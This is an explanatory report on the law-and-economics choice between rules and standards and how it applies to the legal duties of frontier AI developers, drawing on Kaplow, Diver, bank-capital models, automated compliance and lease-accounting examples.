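# Rules versus Standards in the Law of Frontier AI: How Precise Should Developers' Obligations Be?

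## What rules and standards are, and what the law asks of frontier AI developers

Lawmakers can write a legal duty as a rule or as a standard. A rule settles what the duty demands before anyone acts, so a court or agency only has to find the facts afterwards. Under a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, a traffic court only has to determine how fast the car was going. A standard states the duty broadly and leaves someone else to work out later what it demanded. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a judge has to decide after the drive what counted as excessive on that road and in that weather.

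The choice between rules and standards is an old subject in law and economics, the field that studies the costs of laws and their effects on behaviour. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because legislatures in the United States and the European Union have begun to impose duties on the few companies that train the most capable AI models. For each duty, a legislature has to choose how much to decide in advance. It can set a rule, such as a fixed number of hours to report an accident, or a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

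### Before the act or after it

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before individuals act, and adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates this with water pollution. One law might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Another might forbid the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to determine, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Somebody has to do the toxicology under either law, but lawmakers need it to write the first, while a court needs it to apply the second.

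Other writers define rules and standards slightly differently. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) says a rule states a determinate result that follows from certain triggering facts. For example, a driver who exceeds 65 miles per hour has broken the law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on whether AI models judge legal questions as people do, cites the legal theorist Benjamin Zipursky's view that a provision works as a standard when applying it takes a relatively broad capacity for judgment, including reasoning about purposes. The paper gives the example of deciding what counts as a reasonable time for a grocery store to clean up a spill. These definitions sort most laws the same way, but Kaplow's is the most useful for comparing costs because it is based on when someone decides what the law demands. Legal standards in all these senses are different from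 technical standards, the specifications that bodies such as ISO publish.

The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. A law that gives a partial list of hazardous substances, or criteria for recognising them, falls between the two laws on water pollution. Kaplow treats even a vaguely worded law as very nearly a rule if everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, because people can look up the answer before they act. Precedent has a similar effect over time. Once an appeal court has held that an hour is too long to leave a spill on the floor, shopkeepers have something close to a rule, at least for spills left that long.

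Most bodies of law also mix rules and standards, often within a single provision. Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, pointed out that American road law combines speed limits with lawsuits for negligent driving. He added that rules attract exceptions, and that people usually decide whether a case falls under the rule or the exception by looking to the purpose of each, which is how they apply standards. For example, a speed limit with an exception for emergencies is a rule that contains a standard.

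A presumptive rule, which mixes a rule with a standard, applies unless someone shows good reason to depart from it. In 1969, for example, a federal court told the US Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for waivers from its "clear channel" rules, which protected the night-time signals of certain long-range radio stations. A waiver procedure of this sort settles the law's content for ordinary cases and leaves it open for unusual ones, and anyone who claims their case is unusual has to show why.

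### Detail, and the moment of enforcement

Kaplow distinguishes how much of a law's content lawmakers fix in advance, which this report calls precision, from how many distinctions the law draws, which this report calls complexity. (Kaplow himself uses "precision" for the amount of detail.) He thinks people confuse the two when they assume, as they often do, that standards are subtle because a judge may consider everything, and that rules are crude because they leave things out. In practice, a judge who could weigh everything seldom does. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, the parties will not pay for many expert studies and the court will not spend weeks on the file. Tax codes are rules, yet they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay.

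Posner found an association between rules and prevention, and between standards and punishment after an accident, but called it loose. The ban on selling illegal drugs is a clear rule, yet the state enforces it almost entirely by punishing people who have already broken it. With new medicines, the regulator acts mainly before the sale, reviewing tests of safety and efficacy and keeping failing drugs off the market, though a lawmaker can hardly define "safe enough" in advance with a number. The kind of institution does not determine the timing either. Some agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, work mainly through proceedings against past violations, and courts can issue injunctions before a violation occurs.

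The confusion comes from treating the act and the harm as the same moment. A rule settles what the law requires before someone acts, while a standard leaves some of that to be decided afterward, whether or not the act causes harm. If police stop a driver for reckless driving before anyone is hurt, a court must still decide what counted as reckless on that stretch of road. A regulator can therefore enforce a vague duty before any harm occurs, and a court can apply a precise one, such as a 55 mph speed limit, after a crash.

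Posner argues that there is a strong case for regulating in advance where an activity could cause catastrophic injury, partly because whoever caused the catastrophe could not pay for it. He suggests that even if the threat of lawsuits prevented 99 percent of building collapses, the remaining 1 percent might harm society more than the 90 percent of drug offences that punishment fails to prevent. This is a reason for officials to act early, but it does not by itself show that the law they enforce should be precise. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) likewise treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as a separate design question.

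Kaplow suggests that the difference between rules and standards may not matter for licences, because an applicant learns what the law demands before acting, however vague the test. Licensing tests do tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws and proposals that runs to June 2026.

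### Three laws for ageing pilots

The best illustration of how these properties come apart is an old one about aircraft. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined an official who has to say when a commercial pilot must stop flying. The official has a purpose in mind: a pilot should retire when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause (their probability multiplied by their consequences) exceeds what society saves by not having to find and train a replacement. Diver then wrote three laws that might serve this purpose:

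- an age limit, under which nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after turning sixty;
- a risk test, under which nobody may fly one who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident;
- a set of tables that disqualify pilots by combinations of experience, hours flown, age, height, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

The age limit and the tables are both precise rules, but the tables are more complex because they draw perhaps thousands of distinctions, while the age limit draws one. The risk test is a standard that appears simple, although Diver warns that its single judgment may rest on as many smaller inquiries as the tables contain. Telling the examiner to consider age, physical condition, mental alertness, skill and experience would also make the standard more complex. Diver thinks such lists add little clarity, because they leave open what each item means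 and how much weight it gets.

Each law has its own faults. The age limit grounds many pilots who are still safe at sixty-three. This makes it over-inclusive, meaning that it covers conduct the law's purpose does not reach. It may also let a fifty-five-year-old with a failing heart keep flying, which would make it under-inclusive, meaning that it misses conduct the purpose does reach. The tables should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they are hard to use.

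The risk test more or less repeats the purpose, so it avoids these errors only if the people who apply it understand "unreasonable" as the official did. A nervous examiner will ground safe pilots and a lax one will pass dangerous ones, so a standard can be over- or under-inclusive in practice even if its wording looks faultless. Diver writes that greater clarity may substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication. Examiners then make fewer mistakes in applying the law, but the lawmaker is more likely to have written the wrong requirement.

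Diver called a law transparent when its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone shares, accessible when people can apply it without excessive effort, and congruent when it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. He sketched an experiment to measure these qualities, in which researchers would give a sample of pilots a series of hypothetical cases. The share of answers that matched the lawmaker's would indicate congruence, agreement among the pilots would indicate transparency, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. He conceded that such measures would be expensive proxies at best.

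His more troubling point is that the trade-offs seem inescapable. Suppose the official softens the age limit by exempting robust pilots in their sixties. Someone then has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague again, a weightlifting and running test has little to do with flying, and a proper medical definition would require the tables again.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, actually adopted the age limit in 1959. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, praised it as "a model of precise policy articulation". Diver was less sure that its simplicity saved as much as it seemed to. Arbitrary lines lead people to petition for exceptions, and an agency that has to process the petitions may spend much of its savings on hearings.

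### The developers and their duties

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, though each law defines the threshold differently. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests such models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that current laws govern. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, in Seoul in May 2024. Only five (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) appear in CSIS's account of agreements that let the US government test models before release. Neither figure counts the firms bound by any statute, but together they suggest a total of probably a dozen or two, and maybe fewer. The number is small partly by design. New York's law, for instance, combines the scale of a company's training runs with its revenue to target the largest firms, according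 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Every law on frontier AI needs a coverage test to determine which developers owe its duties. The test usually involves training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some proposals would impose a general duty of care. More commonly, a law requires a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Other duties concern evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities, and reports on each new model or on safety incidents. A few laws and bills also require an outside audit. Laws often also protect employees who raise alarms and require developers to secure model files against theft.

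CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI safety, among them six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments, and found four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and mitigate them. The texts differed much more on which companies and harms to cover, and on whether outsiders should check the work. Some of these obligations are already law. According to METR, California's statute took effect in January 2026, the EU's AI Office could enforce the EU's rules from August 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027.

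Very few of these duties are pure rules or pure standards. A deadline in hours is as precise as a speed limit, but it applies only once an event counts as a safety incident, and deciding whether it does can take judgment. Frameworks are even harder to classify. METR notes that under the American state laws, a developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding. The content of the duty is therefore set before the developer acts, as with a rule, but the developer wrote much of it.

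### What bears on the choice

Five considerations bear on how precise any of these duties should be. The most obvious is promulgation cost, the cost to lawmakers of working out and enacting a law's content. Diver divides it into the cost of learning what a law would do and the cost of getting agreement from the people who must vote for it. The cost of agreement helps explain why legislatures like vague words, because members who disagree about whether pilots should retire at sixty or sixty-five can all vote to prohibit unreasonable risk.

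How often a law applies also matters, because lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, and the rule saves effort each time someone consults it. Kaplow cautions that frequency should be measured by conduct rather than lawsuits, since a field with hardly any court cases may be full of people quietly obeying a rule with little effort. Frequency is hard to judge for frontier AI because there are few developers, but each may release several models a year and makes security decisions every day.

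The more firms differ, however, the more over- and under-inclusive a single numerical limit becomes, and the more distinctions a rule needs to fit them. In Diver's example of pollution, the same quantity of the same discharge can do great harm in one stream and little in another, and can be cheap to prevent in one industry and ruinous in another.

Predictability is how well a developer can tell, before it acts, what the law will require. However carefully a judge reasons afterwards, that reasoning improves conduct only to the extent that people foresaw it. Kaplow observes that uncertainty about negligence may make people take too much care, and mentions the suggestion that doctors practise overly defensive medicine for this reason, though very great uncertainty can also lead people to take too little care.

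Firms may also seek loopholes, arranging their affairs to satisfy the words of a law while defeating its purpose. Kaplow gives the example of tax, where more specific law can make evasion easier, so some uncertainty may be worth having. Loophole-seeking matters more when the law measures something a firm controls, such as how much compute an AI company uses, than when it measures something fixed, such as a pilot's age.

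## When precision pays: the economic model

The economic study of how precise laws should be goes back to the 1970s. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) explained the choice between precise and general laws mainly as a way to keep legal costs down. Diver (1983) told officials to weigh how many people would comply, how over- or under-inclusive a law would be, and what it would cost to write and apply. Kaplow (1992) narrowed the question to whether it is cheaper to work out a law's content before people act or afterwards, assuming the content would be the same either way.

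### Three stages and three kinds of actor

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test each new model properly for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It could write a rule, with an agency working out in advance which tests are good enough and publishing a list. Or it could write a standard that requires "adequate testing" and leave a court to work out after an accident which tests would have been adequate. In comparing the two, Kaplow assumes that the agency and the court would arrive at the same list.

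He divides the life of a law into three stages. Lawmakers enact it, people decide how to act (perhaps after paying for legal advice), and an enforcement authority applies it to what they did. A rule costs more to enact, because lawmakers have to do the research. A standard costs more to follow and enforce, because an adviser has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to do the research itself.

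The effect on conduct depends on whether people find out what the law requires, and Kaplow considers three possibilities. In the first, people learn the law's content whether it is a rule or a standard, as a company with a large legal department might. If its lawyers predict correctly, the company does the same thing under either, and only the legal costs differ.

People may also not learn what the law requires, whether it is a rule or a standard. Someone who thinks legal advice is not worth its price will guess at a long list in an official journal just as they would at a phrase such as "adequate testing", so conduct is again the same under both.

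In the last case, people look up a rule because that is cheap, but do not pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply a standard. This is the only case in which the choice between a rule and a standard changes what people do. People who know what the law requires are more likely to do it, so conduct follows a rule's content more closely than a standard's.

Where people learn the law either way, and no judgment affects later cases, the comparison needs five quantities:

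- k is the extra cost of writing the rule, compared with writing the standard;
- c is the extra cost of legal advice for each person who acts under the standard;
- e is the extra cost of each enforcement proceeding under the standard;
- n is the number of people who act;
- p is the chance that a person's act causes harm, which is what leads to a proceeding.

A rule costs more than a standard only if

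k > nc + npe.

The right-hand side covers the extra amount that all n people pay for advice and the extra cost of proceedings for the np people who, on average, cause harm. Lawmakers pay k even if nobody ever acts, but the costs on the right grow with every person who does, so the frequency of the conduct matters a great deal. If people would guess under either a rule or a standard, nobody pays for advice and the condition becomes k > npe. If people would look up a rule but not take advice on a standard, the rule also brings the value of their better conduct, less what they spend on looking it up.

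Frontier developers do not fit any of these cases exactly. They can afford good lawyers, so they will probably take advice whether the law sets a rule or a standard. But until a court has ruled on what "adequate testing" means, a lawyer can only roughly predict the answer. A developer that has paid for advice may still have to guess, and may take too much or too little care as a result.

### Eight developers

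An invented example shows how the condition works. Suppose that writing the rule costs $20 million more than writing the standard, but that the standard adds $0.5 million to the cost of advice each time and $5 million to the cost of each proceeding. Suppose also that each release of a model has a 1 percent chance of causing harm.

As a rough guide to the first figure, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cite a legislative analysis that put the cost to the state of a "Kids Standards Board" at $7.5 million to $15 million a year. An early version of a California bill on companion chatbots would have created the board.

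| Case | Extra advice under the standard | Extra enforcement under the standard | Total for the standard | Extra cost of writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight developers each make one release decision | $4m | $0.4m | $4.4m | $20m |
| Eight developers each make 36 release decisions | $144m | $14.4m | $158.4m | $20m |
| The same 288 decisions, with the rule written twelve times | $144m | $14.4m | $158.4m | $240m |

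With eight decisions in all, the standard is much cheaper, but if each developer makes 36 decisions, or one a month for three years, the rule is cheaper. The switch comes at 37 decisions in all, or between four and five per developer. Eight companies are therefore enough to justify a rule if each faces the same legal question often enough.

The last row shows the costs if testing methods change so quickly that the agency has to rewrite the list every quarter. The standard becomes cheaper again, although the developers are as busy as before. On these numbers, seven versions of the rule would still cost less than the standard, and eight would cost more. An agency would probably spend less on revising a list than on drawing up the first one, but over twelve versions the average cost per version would have to fall below $13.2 million for the rule to be cheaper.

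So a rule is worth writing when developers make many decisions under it before lawmakers have to rewrite it. A high number of decisions is not enough if the rule also needs frequent rewriting. This is a problem for AI regulation, because good practice may change fastest in the years when companies release the most models.

### When the first judgment becomes a precedent

The table assumes that every court starts from nothing. Kaplow also considers what happens if the first judgment binds later courts. The standard turns into a rule at that point, since everyone can now look up the answer. Let m be the number of decisions that people make up to and including the one that leads to the judgment. They pay for extra advice m times, and the extra cost of enforcement arises once. A rule is then more expensive only if

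k > mc + e.

Nobody knows m in advance, but it is possible to calculate an average. If the developers decide one after another, and each decision has the same chance p of causing harm, the expected extra cost of the standard over n decisions is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × (c/p + e).

The first bracket is the chance that at least one harm, and so one judgment, occurs, which is about 94 percent with 288 decisions. On average, the developers make about 94 decisions without knowing the answer and spend $47 million on advice for them. The expected cost of the single proceeding is a little under $5 million. The standard therefore costs about $52 million instead of $158.4 million. The rule is still cheaper at $20 million, but by far less.

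Precedent also limits how much a standard can cost. However many decisions developers make, the formula never gives more than c/p + e, which is $55 million here. An agency that needed $60 million to write the rule could not justify it on legal costs alone, even if developers released a model every day.

This is the most that precedent can do. In practice it would do less, because settled cases produce no precedent, and a court that finds one developer's tests inadequate may say little about what would have been enough. Precedents also go out of date, as rules do. If good practice changes every quarter and each precedent lapses with it, the standard costs about $141 million over the three years, still well under the $240 million for twelve versions of the rule.

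The timing of decisions also matters. If all the developers release models in the same month, each has to get legal advice before any court has ruled, so a later judgment saves them nothing on those releases.

### Firms or decisions

In the inequality, n counts people who each act once, but a developer acts repeatedly and may be able to reuse the same legal advice. Reuse would change the result of the example, because advice makes up $144 million of the standard's $158.4 million cost.

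Suppose each developer pays once for an opinion on what "adequate testing" means and relies on it for all 36 releases. Advice then costs $4 million in total, but enforcement still costs $14.4 million because every release can cause harm. The standard therefore costs $18.4 million, slightly less than the rule. The number of decisions still determines the cost of enforcement, but the cost of advice now depends on the number of firms.

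However, the standard is cheaper only if developers almost always reuse the legal opinions they already have. The eight developers together can buy no more than eleven opinions in three years before the rule becomes cheaper, and they would exceed that limit if half of them each bought a second one.

How often a developer needs new advice depends on how similar its decisions are. A question such as who inside the company may copy the model's files comes up every day in much the same form, so one good answer may last for years. But when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that can do things no earlier model could, advice about the previous model may be of little use, because the old tests may no longer be enough. So n is close to the number of firms for duties like controlling access to the files, and close to the number of releases for duties that govern release decisions.

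Developers could also share legal advice. A law firm that has analysed the duty for one client can analyse it more cheaply for the next, and an industry group could publish guidance for everyone. The advisers would then do once, in private, the work that lawmakers would have done by writing the rule. But the guidance would not bind a court, and companies that drafted it together would have reason to ask little of themselves.

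### Knowledge that arrives late, and harm that cannot be undone

The condition also assumes that the agency and the court would give the law the same content, but they may not if new evidence emerges between their decisions. Suppose an agency lists five tests, and a year later researchers find that one of them misses a dangerous ability. Under the rule, a developer may lawfully keep using the faulty test until the agency changes the list. Under the standard, the developer has a reason to switch, because a court might no longer consider that test adequate.

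This advantage exists only if the discovery comes before the developer acts. If researchers find the fault after the release, a court might still hold it against the developer, but the finding can no longer improve what the developer did. New knowledge therefore favours a standard most when it arrives after the law is enacted and developers learn of it before they act. They often will, since they do much of the research on testing their own models.

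If the harm is irreversible, a standard has a different problem, because the first judgment comes only after the first harm. If each release has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, the first harm takes 100 releases on average, or about a year at eight releases a month. The legal costs of the wait are modest, but if the harm is a pandemic, a court's ruling on which tests would have been adequate comes too late to prevent it.

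The inequality leaves this out because it assumes that people behave the same way under both forms. Where a rule makes them more careful, the value of the harm avoided can be much larger than any legal cost. Suppose the list of tests lowered the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.9 percent per release. Over 288 releases, that would prevent about 0.29 accidents on average. The rule would pay for itself if an accident did more than about $70 million of damage, even if the standard had no extra legal costs. Catastrophes do far more damage than that. But the calculation works only if the list contains the right tests, and a list that gives developers false confidence could raise the chance of harm.

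An agency can avoid some of this by enforcing the standard before harm occurs, for example by reviewing each model before release. In the inequality, p is then the chance of a review, which is 1 if the agency reviews every model. At $5 million each, eight reviews would cost $40 million, twice the cost of writing the rule. Routine reviews should cost less than lawsuits, but the standard also requires $4 million of extra advice. Even with only eight decisions, each review would have to cost less than $2 million for the standard to be cheaper than the rule. Early enforcement makes a standard safer but more expensive, which strengthens the case for settling at least part of its content in advance.

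All of this assumes that the state enforces the law. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models a state that sometimes lacks the means to enforce its laws. If a company plainly breaks a rule and nothing happens, other companies learn that the state is weak and that they can break the rule too. Under a standard, inaction is harder to interpret, because the state may have thought the company's conduct good enough. Uncertain companies may therefore keep complying with a law that the state could not enforce. A new agency with a small staff might prefer standards for this reason, though the advantage lasts only while companies remain unsure how weak it is.

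### What only the firms know

In Kaplow's model, lawmakers can find out the right level of care by paying for research. But some of the facts they need, such as how much a precaution would cost each company, may be known only to the companies. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model this situation in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, using the capital that banks hold against losses as an example.

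In their model, each bank chooses high or low capital. High capital benefits the public but costs banks money, some much more than others. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to hold high capital, but it does not know which banks those are or how many there are, and it has to set one requirement for all.

Under a rule, the regulator sets the capital requirement based on the costs it expects, and the banks comply. Under a standard, it announces only that banks must take due care, then sets the requirement after seeing how much capital they choose. A bank that fell short must raise its capital and pay an extra adjustment cost for doing so late. A bank that holds more than required can pay the adjustment cost to cut back.

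The standard can do better because the banks' first choices reveal information. In a numerical example from Kotowski and colleagues, high capital at one bank is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and a later adjustment costs 0.05. The regulator considers every proportion of low-cost banks, from none to all, equally likely. High capital therefore costs 0.55 on average, more than it is worth, so the best rule requires nothing and produces no gain.

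Under the standard, low-cost banks raise their capital straight away and high-cost banks wait. Each bank treats its own costs as a clue to everyone else's, so low-cost banks expect a strict requirement and high-cost banks expect a lenient one. If more than 55 percent of the banks have raised their capital, the regulator requires high capital from all of them; otherwise it sets the low requirement. The low-cost banks turn out to have raised too much 55 percent of the time, and the high-cost banks too little 45 percent of the time. Even after subtracting the losses from these mistakes, society gains 0.076 per bank on average.

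The standard's gain is larger when the regulator knows less about how many banks have low costs. If the regulator is fairly confident that about half do, the gain is 0.046 instead of 0.076. If its uncertainty shrinks further, the rule becomes relatively more attractive.

In the model, however, banks find it worthwhile to reveal their types only if the adjustment cost is no higher than the cost of high capital to a low-cost bank, which is 0.1 in the example. If the adjustment cost is higher, no bank will risk having to reverse its choice. All the banks then choose the same thing, so the regulator learns nothing and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

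The number of firms also matters. In a large industry, no single bank can influence the requirement, so each chooses the capital level that suits its costs. A single large bank knows that the regulator is watching it, so if adjustment is expensive, it can choose low capital and rely on the regulator to conclude that forcing a change would now cost more than it was worth. Kotowski and colleagues describe this as a credibility problem for strict standards. A rule avoids the problem because the regulator sets the requirement before the bank chooses its capital.

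They expect most industries to fall somewhere between these extremes. Frontier AI has so few developers that it is closer to the single bank than most industries are. A leading developer could train a model without a costly precaution and then truthfully argue that adding it would require retraining the model. The danger is smaller for precautions that a company can add late at little cost, such as running more tests before a release. The economic model therefore supports rules for precautions that developers have to build in early, and wider use of standards where they can correct a mistake cheaply.

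Two of the model's assumptions are less realistic for AI. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator must treat all firms alike, because tailored requirements are often too complicated or politically impossible. With so few frontier developers, tailoring looks more feasible. The model also leaves out taxes and lawsuits. A charge between 0.1 and 1 on every bank with low capital would lead the low-cost banks to raise their capital and the rest to pay the charge, so the regulator would not need to know which banks were which. But the legislature would have to pass such a charge, and a company that caused a catastrophe probably could not pay the damages a court awarded.

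### If machines give the advice

Advice is the largest cost of the standard in the example, so making it much cheaper could reverse the result. O'Keefe and Frazier think AI will make advice much cheaper. They predict that AI agents will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision, which they call automated compliance. These tasks include testing models for dangerous abilities, searching them for flaws, filing reports, following changes in the law, and turning legal requirements into company procedures.

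Only some compliance costs affect the choice between a rule and a standard. In Kaplow's model, c covers just the extra cost of finding out what a vague law requires. That includes keeping up with the law and translating it into procedures, but not running the tests, which a developer has to do whether the law lists them or simply requires adequate ones. Cheaper testing makes AI regulation less costly but does not favour rules or standards.

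With 288 decisions, the standard is cheaper than the rule only if the extra advice (c) costs less than about $19,400 per decision, a fall of 96 percent from $0.5 million. A 90 percent cut in c would lower the cost of the standard to $28.8 million, which is still more than the cost of the rule.

AI might also make rules cheaper to write. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could use it to draft and compare many versions of a rule, and to analyse comments on them. Cheaper drafting would help rules most where the agency must rewrite them often, which is where standards now have the advantage. But if k, c and e all fell by the same proportion, the comparison would not change. Which form AI will favour depends on which cost falls fastest, and that is hard to predict.

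Some compliance costs will remain in any case. O'Keefe and Frazier disagree with Paul Ohm, a law professor who expects these costs to fall almost to zero. They point out that AI agents cannot guard a data centre, that some testing requires human testers, and that no machine can shorten a six-month legal waiting period. They also worry that a law taking effect today imposes its costs before the tools to reduce them exist.

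Their solution is an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once machines can do most of the compliance work. Their sample bill would fine anyone who exported certain models without permission. It would cover models trained with more than $10 million of computing that made someone without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost of doing so. The bill would come into force a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the covered models. The system would have to make errors of either kind in no more than 1 percent of cases, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and be available to every company on fair terms. All these figures are placeholders for legislators to change.

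The sketch shows that a law can contain exact numbers and still be hard to apply. A developer cannot look up whether its model makes a novice 50 percent more likely to succeed, and human experts currently have to run studies to find out. An approved tool would let the developer find out cheaply before it acted, which is the main benefit of a rule. The drawback is that the law would take effect too late if models became dangerous before anyone built a reliable tool. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the idea suits policymakers who worry more about regulating too early than too late. They also note that a malicious developer could use the tool's results to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

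In a related proposal, O'Keefe and Frazier would leave the underlying duty vague but add a safe harbour. A developer that properly used an approved compliance tool would be presumed to have complied, or its use of the tool might even be conclusive proof that it had taken reasonable care. Developers who used the tool would have something close to a rule, while everyone else remained under the standard. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the safe harbour to companies that gave the tool misleading information. They would also prefer regulators to wait until several suppliers offered such tools, because a single supplier could charge too much.

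### A command for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017) go further in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, claiming that technology will make the choice between the two unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, one for each possible situation. For example, a display in a car would show the speed allowed at that moment, given the weather, the traffic and the road, in place of a fixed speed limit or a ban on excessive speed. The driver would know exactly what to do, as under a rule, and the command would fit the circumstances, as under a good standard.

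Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws a different conclusion from the same trend. It argues that the chief disadvantage of standards is their uncertainty, which computers will reduce by making the law easier to search and court decisions easier to predict. Standards and judge-made law would then become more attractive, because they can adapt to new facts without new legislation. In Kaplow's terms, it predicts a fall in c, while Casey and Niblett describe a fall in the cost of writing extremely detailed law.

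If timing separates rules from standards, a micro-directive is a rule. Its content exists before the driver acts, and a court only has to check what the display showed and how fast the car went. The machine removes the burden of complexity. A pilot would not mind how many distinctions Diver's tables contained if a machine read them for him. On this view, Casey and Niblett have described a very good rule, and the distinction between rules and standards still holds.

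It still matters who decides what the machine should aim at. Divided legislators can agree on vague words, but a machine's goal has to specify how much delay or expense a given gain in safety is worth. If legislators set a crude goal, the machine will produce many precise commands that are all slightly wrong. If they leave the goal vague, the machine's builders will settle it for them, perhaps without anyone noticing.

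A developer could also try to manipulate the machine by describing the same release in slightly different ways until it received permission, much as companies arrange transactions to fall just outside a precise threshold. The machine would depend on what the developer chose to disclose, and developers know far more about their own models than any regulator does. Requiring accurate information would help, but someone would then have to judge whether a description was accurate enough.

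The most serious difficulty for frontier AI is the shortage of cases. A machine can learn what makes driving dangerous from millions of journeys and accidents. But there are only a few frontier developers, courts have hardly begun to apply the laws that cover them, and the harms that most worry legislators have not happened. A machine determining which tests were adequate for an entirely new kind of model would have little more information than the developer's lawyers.

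## Lease accounting: how firms design around a precise threshold

For about forty years, American companies wrote leases that stopped just short of a numerical limit. Kaplow's cost comparison leaves this behaviour out because it treats what people do as fixed, apart from whether they comply. Leases show what can happen when well-advised companies can change the thing a rule measures.

### The four tests

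A company that needs a machine can buy it with borrowed money or lease it. If the company borrows, its balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) shows both the machine and the loan, whereas a one-month rental appears there as neither an asset nor a debt. A long lease falls between the two, because the company may use the machine for most of its working life and owe nearly the full price, much as if it had bought the machine on credit.

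In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting requirements for US companies, issued FAS 13 to separate leases that resembled purchases from the rest. Accountants call such a document a standard, though FAS 13 worked mainly as a rule in Kaplow's sense. Its stated aim was broad: a lease should count as a purchase if it transferred substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership. To apply it, according to a June 2005 report by the staff of the SEC, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, companies used four tests. A lease was a "capital lease", and went on the balance sheet, if it met any one of them:

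- it transferred ownership to the customer by the end of its term;
- it let the customer buy the asset at a price well below its expected value at that time;
- it ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's estimated economic life;
- the present value of the minimum payments (their worth today, allowing for interest) was at least 90 percent of the asset's fair value.

Any other lease was an "operating lease", for which the company recorded the rent as an expense each year and disclosed the future payments only in the notes to its accounts. The company therefore put either the whole cost of a lease on its balance sheet or none of it.

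An invented example shows how little a company had to change. Suppose a $10 million machine should last ten years and the right interest rate is 8 percent. The supplier offers an eight-year lease, with rent due at the end of each year. The customer's adviser suggests seven years at a slightly higher rent.

| | First draft | Final lease | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 years | 7 years | – |
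| Share of the machine's life | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Annual rent | $1.6m | $1.71m | – |
| Present value of the rent | $9.19m | $8.90m | – |
| Share of the machine's value | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| Debt on the balance sheet | $9.19m | none | – |

The customer still owes almost $12 million in rent over the seven years. The supplier takes slightly more risk, because it now earns its 8 percent only if the machine is worth about $1.88 million after seven years, instead of $1.49 million after eight. The contract can include an option to renew at the market rent in case the customer wants an eighth year. Raising the rent by only $19,000 a year would bring the lease to the 90 percent limit and add $9 million of debt to the customer's balance sheet.

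The difference could determine whether the customer's bank can demand early repayment. Suppose the customer has $20 million of debt and $20 million of equity, and the bank can demand early repayment if debt exceeds 1.3 times equity, or $26 million. The first draft of the lease would put the customer over that limit by raising its debt to about $29 million, while the final lease would leave its debt at $20 million.

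The tests were also less exact than they looked, because they relied on estimates over which the company had some influence. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the present value of the same rent would have been 92 percent of the machine's value. If the machine had been expected to last nine years, a seven-year lease would have covered 78 percent of its life. Either estimate would have made the final lease a capital lease.

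### What companies did

Firms began responding as soon as FAS 13 took effect. Most had previously reported their capital leases only in footnotes, but the standard required them to move those leases to the balance sheet. For heavy users of capital leases, this could double reported debt. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) studied the effects of the change in *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards*.

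Imhoff and Thomas compared companies by how many capital leases they had kept in footnotes, first across a large database and then in a sample of 158. The companies with the most footnoted leases cut their capital leases substantially and used more operating leases instead. They also leased less overall, raised more equity and reduced ordinary borrowing.

Only some of this was loophole-seeking. A company that raises equity to reduce its debt has changed its finances, while one that rewrites an eight-year lease as a seven-year lease has changed very little. The totals also don't show how many of the new operating leases were old capital leases redrafted to miss the limits, since some companies may have wanted shorter leases once long ones became unattractive.

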